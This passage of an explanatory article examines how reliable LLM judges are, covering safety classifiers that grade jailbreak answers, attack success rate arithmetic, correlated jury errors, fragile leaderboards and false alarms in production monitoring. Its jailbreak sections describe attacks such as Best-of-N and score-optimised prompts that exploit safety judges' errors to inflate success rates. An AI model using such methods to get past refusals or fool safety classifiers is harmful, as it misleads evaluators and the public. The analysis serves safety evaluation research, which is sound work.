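However, newer models were not always better judges. GPT-5.4 mini did worse than GPT-4.1 mini on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and the drop on MT-Bench is probably too large to be chance. Position bias rose slightly in all four upgrades between larger models. GPT-5.4 was more sensitive to answer order than GPT-4.1 on MT-Bench, where the flip rate rose from 7.8% to 11.4%, but less sensitive on JudgeBench, where it fell from 18.1% to 10.5%.

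Some of these results may understate the newer models' performance, because Norman and colleagues suppressed or limited the models' reasoning where they could. The newest models in the study date from March 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

Better models thus avoid many errors that earlier models made on difficult questions with correct answers, but that progress does not show how well they perform on other tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were among the strongest models of 2025, and both missed the demographic bias that Rwandan doctors reported. Newer models may detect it, but higher scores on mathematics and coding are not evidence that they do.

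A judge model can also change without the user choosing a new one. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update the models they host without announcing it, but they did not measure how much this changes verdicts. A user can detect such changes by regularly running the judge on a fixed set of answers with trusted labels.

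## Judging whether an output is harmful

Safety research provides the hardest published test of the third premise. Developers typically validate a safety judge, a model that labels answers as harmful or harmless, on a fixed set of ordinary outputs. Researchers then use it on answers to jailbreaks, prompts altered to get past a chatbot's refusals. Those answers can be garbled, evasive or only partly compliant, so good agreement on the validation set may not carry over to them.

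Some safety judges are general chat models prompted to judge whether an output is harmful. Others, such as Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier, are language models trained specifically for this task.

### How verdicts become an attack success rate

Researchers usually summarise a test of this kind as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge labels harmful. That rate depends on the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it marks harmful, and its specificity, the share of harmless answers it marks harmless:

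reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 grades 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, it flags 90 of the harmful answers and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. The reported rate of harmful answers is then 27%, although the true rate is 10%, and two-thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. Raising the sensitivity to 1 would increase the reported rate to 28%, but raising the specificity to 0.99 instead would bring it down to 9.9%.

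The same judge can make two equally safe systems look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of the attacks on each system succeed and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge correctly identifies 76% of successful attacks (its sensitivity) and 84% of failed ones (its specificity) on the first system, compared with 90% and 70% on the second. The paper also describes a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harmful behaviour, but seldom made this mistake with other models.

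Many tests give the chatbot several attempts at each request and count a success if any answer is harmful. In one published comparison, a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the older one had a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each of 160 requests 50 times without any jailbreak, and their judge rated at least one answer harmful for 83% of the requests.

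False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 98% of requests after 392 attempts at each, even if the chatbot never gave a harmful answer. This assumes that the errors are independent, and the figure would be lower if the judge tended to treat similar answers to the same request alike.

### Judges under attack

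*A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) tested how well safety judges perform under three changes from their validation data. Attacks can distort an answer's wording, chatbots differ in style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

The researchers gave four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 100 dangerous requests from HarmBench, both in plain wording and using several attacks. A version of a judge called StrongREJECT then screened the answers, and people labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers, and paid labellers who had passed a short quiz labelled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The scale ran from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with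 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 answers as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, so it was wrong about the other 78%. (The paper swaps the two percentages and calls the mix "relatively balanced".) StrongREJECT's general false-alarm rate may differ, because some attacks and requests contributed many more answers than others.

Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier then judged the answers. To compare attacks and chatbots, the researchers used a subset of 2,746 answers. Half the answers for each combination of attack and chatbot were harmful, so a coin flip would score 50%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. With plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model.

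A different cutoff between harmful and harmless would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, JailJudge scored a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time.

No judge performed well in all settings. Answers from the larger chatbots were slightly easier to judge than those from the smaller ones, and the judges' accuracy varied widely between requests. An attack that made one chatbot's answers hard to judge did not necessarily have the same effect on another's.

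Agreement between the judges did not guarantee accuracy either. On several requests they were almost unanimous but mostly wrong, and their average scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings. A majority vote of these judges would have repeated many of their mistakes.

### What the screening step changes

The study concludes that judges do little better than a coin flip in adversarial safety tests, but its accuracy figures cover only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. The human labellers therefore didn't see most of the clear refusals, which are easy to judge. Including them would have raised the figures. For example, a judge that is right about all of 800 obvious refusals but only 55% of 200 other answers is 91% accurate overall.

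Screening also made the harmless answers unusually hard, since every one of them had already fooled a judge. This seems to have mattered a great deal, because for Llama 3.1 8B the answers to unaltered requests were among the hardest to judge. They should have been easy if distortion by attacks were the main problem.

The human labels may also explain some of the errors. Level 2 (harmless) covers answers that seem to engage with the request but give incomplete information, and level 3 (harmful) covers partial compliance with incomplete instructions. A judge that draws the line between these levels slightly differently will be marked wrong on borderline answers. The study is strong evidence that one judge's "harmful" verdicts need checking and that other judges check them poorly, but much weaker evidence that judges perform near chance on everything a chatbot writes under attack.

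### Attacks that looked stronger than they were

False alarms can change which attack seems most effective. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate was Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts at a request. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, and Best-of-N fell to last place. (In the example above, this correction would turn 27% into 9%, just under the true 10%, because it ignores the harmful answers that the judge missed.)

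With enough attempts, Best-of-N will eventually produce a harmless output that the judge flags as harmful, even though the attack isn't designed to exploit the judge's errors. Other attacks use a judge's scores to improve their prompts, which can lead to outputs that score high without being harmful. The study's evidence that this happened is indirect. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed. If the attacks were getting better at exploiting the judges' errors, the judges' scores should have risen, but they did not do so consistently. The analysis included only flagged answers, which probably hid some of the change.

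The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before declaring a success. If 22% of flagged answers are truly harmful and the judge's errors are independent, ten flagged answers have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful answer, compared with 22% for a single flagged answer. The benefit will be smaller where a judge consistently misjudges a particular type of answer.

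They also propose two datasets:

- **ReliableBench** contains the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, with an average of 70%. It is meant for testing chatbots and attacks.
- **JudgeStressTest** contains 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. It is meant for testing judges.

ReliableBench's 70% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the requests after seeing the results. The benchmark also leaves out the harms that judges are worst at recognising, so a chatbot that does well on it could still be unsafe in those areas. For JudgeStressTest, the researchers checked whether a judge that was not used to select the difficult answers would also misjudge them. On answers that the other three judges all got wrong, one left-out judge's accuracy fell to 17%, far below chance, which shows that the judges shared many errors.

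### Why other studies report better judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reported much more favourable results. It compared six safety judges on two sets of answers to jailbreaks, JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva. Three people had labelled each of the 400 answers in JailbreakQR, with good agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823). The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer addresses each one. It judged 92.3% of the answers in JailbreakQR correctly and 95.2% of those in JailMeter-Eva. A prompted version of StrongREJECT came second on both sets, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

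In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic evaluators on 1,040 answers that two older Llama models gave under one attack. The first author labelled all the answers and found 48 harmful. All three studies include the HarmBench classifier, so they can be compared. The second share and the last accuracy figure in the table are calculated from the published error rates and counts.

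| Study | Answers that people labelled | Share harmful | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, plain requests | Flagged by another judge | 50%, by design | 45% and 58% for two chatbots |
| Mu, JailbreakQR | A sample that includes refusals | About 53% | 88.3% |
| Wan and colleagues | All answers under one attack | 4.6% | 97.4% |

The classifier's 97.4% is only slightly higher than the 95.4% an evaluator would have scored by calling every answer harmless. The classifier found just 27 of the 48 harmful answers.

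About half the answers are harmful in both of the first two rows, so the share of harmful answers doesn't explain the gap between them. The easy refusals in JailbreakQR are unlikely to be the main reason either, because the better judges also did well on JailMeter-Eva, which excludes refusals. The most likely remaining cause is that nobody had selected Mu's answers for having triggered a judge. The chatbots and the human labelling rules also differed, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

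In Mu's tests, a judge could be accurate overall and still raise many false alarms. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate on JailMeter-Eva, but its published error rates imply that about 30 of the 85 answers it flagged were harmless. It also missed about 18 of the 73 successful jailbreaks. These misses partly offset the false alarms in the total, so the judge would report a jailbreak success rate of 26%, compared with a true rate of 22%.

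Researchers who check a judge on their own data also often report good agreement. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), GPT-4o's agreement with the majority of three experts was 0.983 on samples of 50 answers per type of attack, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.991. GPT-4o did best of several candidate judges on the same sample, so its figure may be slightly too high. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five judges with the labels of three people on 500 answers from models that handle sound and video. The kappa between the vote and the people was 0.82, close to the 0.84 between the people themselves. Where human labellers agree this well, they probably share a clear idea of what counts as harm, which gives a judge a fair chance of matching them.

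### Where the line for harm falls

Safety judges sometimes disagree because they define harm differently. In Wan and colleagues' study, Llama 3 responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the story as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and a GPT-4o judge with written criteria treated it as parody. The human labelling rule also depended on the topic. Step-by-step help with weapons or hacking counted as harmful even if it would not work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm.

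The GPT-4o judge with written criteria came closest to the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. OpenAI's moderation tool had the lowest kappa, 0.21, even though its overall attack success rate of 5.6% was close to the 4.6% from the human labels. It found only 13 of the 48 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 45 others, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Such errors can also change which model appears more vulnerable. The moderation tool rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable than Llama 2, while the human labels showed little difference. With the HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

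The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one judge scored outputs from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted. Readers often can't tell which standard a study used. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers, of which 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. It can also be doubtful whether the requests are harmful. The 160 "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused included one for tips on adult dating apps, and a helpful answer to that would hardly be a safety failure.

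*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) splits harm into legitimisation, the extent to which an answer treats dangerous behaviour as acceptable, and enablement, the extent to which it helps someone carry it out. Each gets a score from 0 to 2, and for most kinds of harm a 2 on either makes the answer a violation. When nine people labelled the same 40 answers, their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimisation and 0.63 for enablement. The verdict can be more reliable than the scores because different scores can lead to the same verdict. For example, one person may give an answer 2 for legitimisation and 1 for enablement while another gives it 1 and 2, and both count it as a violation.

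Maple and colleagues used 859 human-labelled answers to choose and calibrate their judges, which still tended to label safe answers unsafe. Across eight chatbots, the reported rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without jailbreaks to 18.7% with them. If the judges' error rates were the same in both conditions, false alarms would raise both reported rates but shrink the difference between them. With the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8 from the earlier example, a true rise of 10 points would appear as 7. But if jailbreaks also caused more false alarms, the reported rise could be too large. Three of the larger chatbots appeared safer with jailbreaks than without, and the researchers list the judges' behaviour among the possible reasons.

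Well-known safety judges can disagree about what counts as harmful, so choosing one does not settle the definition. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven safety judges on the same answers and found low overall agreement, with a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.23. Pairwise kappa ranged from 0.033, which is near chance, to 0.668. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

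## From single errors to wrong conclusions

People usually use a judge to evaluate many answers, so they can learn what share of a chatbot's answers is correct, which of two chatbots is better, or whether a product has a rare but serious fault. The fourth premise is that the judge's remaining errors cancel out when its verdicts are combined.

Some judge errors average out over many answers. If a judge accepts 62% of a system's answers on average, chance typically moves that figure by about five points in a sample of 100 answers, but by only half a point in a sample of 10,000. More data shrinks this random error but not systematic error. If the true rate is 60%, the judge's average will still be two points too high, however many answers it grades.

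Even random mistakes can shift a total. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are correct and a judge gets a random fifth of its verdicts wrong. Out of every 100 answers, it wrongly rejects 18 and wrongly accepts only two, because there are far more correct answers than incorrect ones. It therefore reports a pass rate of 74% instead of 90%. The mistakes would cancel out only if half the answers were correct.

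### Pass rates and reversed rankings

Pass rates follow the same formula as attack success rates, with "correct" in place of "harmful" and "wrong" in place of "harmless":

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, it usually gets the gaps between systems wrong but ranks them correctly. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a system with a true score of 30% appears to score 48%, and one with a true score of 95% appears to score 87%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same.

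The order can reverse when the judge's error rates differ between systems. In this example, the judge accepts more of system B's wrong answers, perhaps because they sound more confident.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 56% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Correct answers accepted, per 100 answers | 54 | 50.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 8 | 13.2 |
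| Observed pass rate | 62% | 63.6% |

System A is four points better but appears 1.6 points worse. With 200 answers from each system, System B would come out ahead in about 63% of tests. With 20,000, it would come out ahead in more than 99.9%, so a larger test makes the wrong conclusion almost certain.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

Anyone who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can reverse the formula:

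true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For system A, this gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.60, and for system B, (0.636 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.56. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. People label a sample of answers, called a calibration set, and comparing the judge's verdicts with these labels gives estimates of its sensitivity and specificity.

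Those estimates have their own random error, which the correction magnifies. Suppose people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from system A. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about seven points either way, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers. For system B, the margin is almost nine points. A developer would need about 1,500 labels per system to have even a 50% chance of finding A's four-point lead statistically significant.

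The developer could also ignore the judge and calculate system A's pass rate from 200 randomly chosen answers that people have labelled. The margin of error would again be about seven points, so in this case the judge adds almost no precision. Lee and colleagues worked out that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge helps only if both are above about 0.85 and the true rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. For example, when both are 0.9, the corrected judge estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone for true rates between 17% and 83%.

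None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this standard, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on AlpacaEval. In their test of win rates for six chatbots, the correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time. But those intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

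### When the correction makes things worse

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set as on the answers it grades. It allows the share of correct answers to differ between the two sets, which Lee and colleagues regard as an advantage because a developer could label one calibration set and reuse it for later systems. But in the example above, sensitivity and specificity estimated on system A's answers would be wrong for system B.

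Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how serious this problem can be with real models. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows the lead each method estimated, in percentage points.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
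|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with a set for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with a set for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large for Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large for Gemma 4 31B. In both cases, the confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result would have looked statistically sound. Separate calibration sets removed the false certainty, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful.

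Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, shows the cause. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

PPI++ avoids this division. It starts with the human pass rate on the labelled sample and adds part of the difference between the judge's pass rate on the full set and its pass rate on that sample. Suppose people accept 58% of the sample, while the judge accepts 60% of the sample and 62% of the full set. With a weight of 0.7 for the judge, the estimate is 58 + 0.7 × (62 − 60) = 59.4%. A worse judge gets a lower weight, so the estimate depends mostly on the human labels.

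In biology, PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at almost three times the true size. An unrepresentative labelled sample could explain this, since both judges were weak and their estimates were similar. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, PPI++ was within about a point of the truth. But the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 to 8.9 points, even though the judges' J values did not differ significantly between the models. Fiedler chose these two subjects for their contrast, so they show that a correction can make results worse but not how often this happens.

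*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

### How much a jury can help

Another approach is to reduce the errors before adding up the verdicts, by having several judges vote. If K judges each have accuracy p and make their mistakes independently, the probability that the majority is right is:

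Σ C(K, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than K/2

C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the K judges are right. With five judges, each with an accuracy of 0.8, the probability is 0.205 that exactly three are right, 0.410 that four are, and 0.328 that all five are, so the majority is right 94% of the time.

This calculation fails if the judges tend to be wrong on the same items. In the extreme case, all five are right on the same 80% of items and wrong on the same 20%, so the jury is no better than one judge.

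*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses a beta-binomial model for the cases in between. It allows the chance of a correct verdict to vary from item to item, following a beta distribution with parameters α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1 and ρ is the error correlation. The probability of exactly k correct votes becomes:

C(K, k) × B(k + α, K − k + β) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function. As ρ approaches 0, every item becomes equally hard and the result approaches the independent case. As ρ approaches 1, the judges are almost always all correct or all wrong. At a correlation of 0.7, a majority vote of five judges who are each 80% accurate is correct only 81% of the time.

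The study measured these correlations by running each judge repeatedly at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar, they were 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. The formula that assumes independent votes missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the beta-binomial model. The beta-binomial model came this close partly because the researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes.

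The main example of a jury that barely helped, Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar, is less informative than it seems because the judge is wrong more than half the time. Independent voting should make such a judge worse, and the formula predicts 43% accuracy with five votes. Instead, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The high correlation between votes prevented this drop, but it also removes most of the possible gain for judges that are right more than half the time.

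### Mixing model families

In the same study, juries that mixed models from different companies still did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Kohli ran a larger test of whether different models make different mistakes, using nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges classified how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

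On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1) × average correlation)

With an error correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time.

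Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the correlation was higher, at 0.44, on RewardBench, where each pair of answers has a designated better one. Judges from different families were only slightly less correlated (0.39) than judges from the same family (about 0.44), and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

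*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges on RewardBench, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The table uses the beta-binomial model to show how correlations of these sizes would affect a jury of five judges, each 80% accurate.

| Error correlation | Where researchers found a similar value | Accuracy of the jury |
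|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere; independent errors | 94% |
| 0.2 | Ten open-weight models | 87% |
| 0.4 | Nine models from seven families | 83% |
| 0.7 | Repeated runs of a MiniMax model | 81% |
| 0.95 | Repeated runs of a Qwen3 model | 80% |

Mixing models therefore does appear to be better than repeating one model, though the values come from different tasks. The table also assumes that all five judges are equally accurate. In practice, weaker judges can outvote a stronger one. Kohli's jury was no better than its best member on any dataset except the first, where it led by an insignificant 0.2 points:

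| Dataset | Jury of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

More elaborate voting rules hardly changed this. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI by just 0.2 points.

The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to juries, because nobody can identify the best judge without trusted labels. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the jury was on average 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Kohli also reports that *Replacing Judges with Juries* found that panels of small, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets. A mixed jury is a reasonable choice for a user who has no trusted labels, though a user who has them may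 do better, and spend less, by using them to find the best judge.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula for the effective number of judges describes the variance of the judges' average error only if their errors are equally variable. For right-or-wrong verdicts, this generally means that the judges must be about equally accurate. The effective number also doesn't directly measure how often a majority vote will be right.

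A jury of LLM judges can create false confidence if a statistical test treats every vote as independent. If ten judges compare 250 pairs of answers, they cast 2,500 votes. At the correlation that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured, such a test would understate the variance by a factor of about 2.85, so its confidence interval should be about 1.7 times as wide. The paper's safer test counts each pair of answers as one observation, however many judges voted on it.

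### Leaderboards that depend on a few votes

Leaderboards combine thousands of verdicts into one ranking, often with the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each system a score and calculates the chance that one system beats another from the difference between their scores. An unexpected result has much more influence than an expected one. If a system has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as strongly as a win pulls it up (0.95 against 0.05).

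In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the ranking to confirm the change.

| Leaderboard | Source of the votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
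|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing two human votes from Chatbot Arena moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. It had lost those votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Rankings based on human votes were about as fragile as those based on LLM verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, it took fewer human votes to change which models were in the top 1, 5, 10 or 20, but fewer LLM verdicts to change which were in the top 3. On MT-Bench, the LLM-based rankings were more fragile in every comparison. Huang and colleagues conclude that neither source is systematically worse, and suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its carefully written questions and expert raters. Its six models also differ greatly in ability.

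These are worst-case removals, and deleting nine verdicts at random would almost never change the leader. The result means that the top two systems are nearly tied and a few odd votes can decide between them, not that such rankings are mostly noise. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, senior author Tamara Broderick argues that nobody can assume such a leader will consistently do better in use.

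A ranking that passes this test can still be wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer answer could put the most long-winded system first by such a wide margin that removing hundreds of verdicts would make no difference.

### Recovering the conclusions of human studies

Judges can score individual answers imperfectly and still reach the same overall conclusion as people. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) tested this on three published human evaluations. Two other teams had repeated each evaluation under closely matched conditions. In every case, one repeat agreed with the original and the other contradicted it.

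Groups of three or four LLMs then did the same rating tasks, with instructions that followed the original ones as closely as possible. Each time, their ratings agreed with the original study and the repeat that supported it. In an evaluation of meeting summaries, the scores from all nine groups of LLMs correlated with the original scores at about 0.9 or higher, while scores from the contradictory repeat had a correlation of about zero with those from every other evaluation. In an evaluation of basketball reports, both the LLMs and the people in the original study ranked reports from a simple template last, but these reports came first in the contradictory repeat.

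Huidrom and Belz conclude that LLMs can help decide which of two conflicting human studies to believe, provided the LLMs agree strongly with each other and with only one of the studies. They don't propose that LLMs replace human evaluation in general. They write that judges must be compared with people again for each new task or field, which users had hoped to avoid.

The evidence favours the fourth premise but is thin. One of the three evaluations compared only three systems, and with three points, a correlation of 0.95 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The nine groups that rated meeting summaries were far from independent because they drew on the same six models, and any two groups of four shared at least two. The researchers chose the three cases because the human results conflicted, so the study can't show how often judges would reach the same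 conclusions as human evaluations in general.

### Rare failures and the base rate

When a company uses a judge to find the few seriously wrong answers its product gives, the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) depends heavily on how common those answers are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are faulty, and a judge flags all 100 but also flags 1% of the rest. It raises 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its flags are correct, even though 99% of its verdicts are correct. To reach 50% precision, it would have to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the sound answers.

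*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Its 21 judges each look for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, excessive praise or an answer that stops mid-sentence. They send flagged answers to analysts instead of blocking them, and the analysts decide whether the product needs a change. Over six months, the judges gave 2.5 million verdicts, of which 140,000 were failures. A second LLM did not confirm 94% of those failures. In one case, an upgrade to the judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become worse.

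The company made three changes:

- Most judges now run several times on an answer, up to five, and flag it only if every run finds a failure.
- Each kind of failure has its own choice of judge model.
- Many rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous or to affect most of the answer, so that one item on a checklist no longer triggers a flag.

The team compared the old and new versions on 2,482 synthetic cases, with 21 verdicts on each. Flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

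| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The drop in false alarms is too large to dismiss, but the rise in confirmed failures is less certain. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, while the team dismissed many of the earlier ones using fixed rules, which may have missed some real failures. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were truncated or malformed answers, which are comparatively easy to recognise. Only 13 of the other 58 flags (22%) were correct.

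Precision could also be lower in real use. Rohlfs and colleagues adjusted the judges and measured the result on the same synthetic cases, and they say the failures they look for are too rare in real traffic to measure directly. If failures were ten times rarer than confirmed failures were in the synthetic set, and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about 9% of flags would be right.

Requiring every run to agree also makes it easier to miss a failure. If a judge catches 90% of failures and its runs err independently, three runs will all catch the same failure only 73% of the time. To check for this, the team assembled 570 severe failures, some drafted by LLMs and all reviewed by people, and the new judges caught every one. But these cases were synthetic and deliberately unambiguous, so the result is weak evidence about how well the judges catch milder failures. Some judges were tested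 on only 12 such cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

The study can't show how much the repeated runs contributed, because the team also changed the models and rubrics. Rohlfs and colleagues think the stricter rule suits a queue that guides product decisions, where false alarms waste analysts' time, but not a system that screens messages before students see them.
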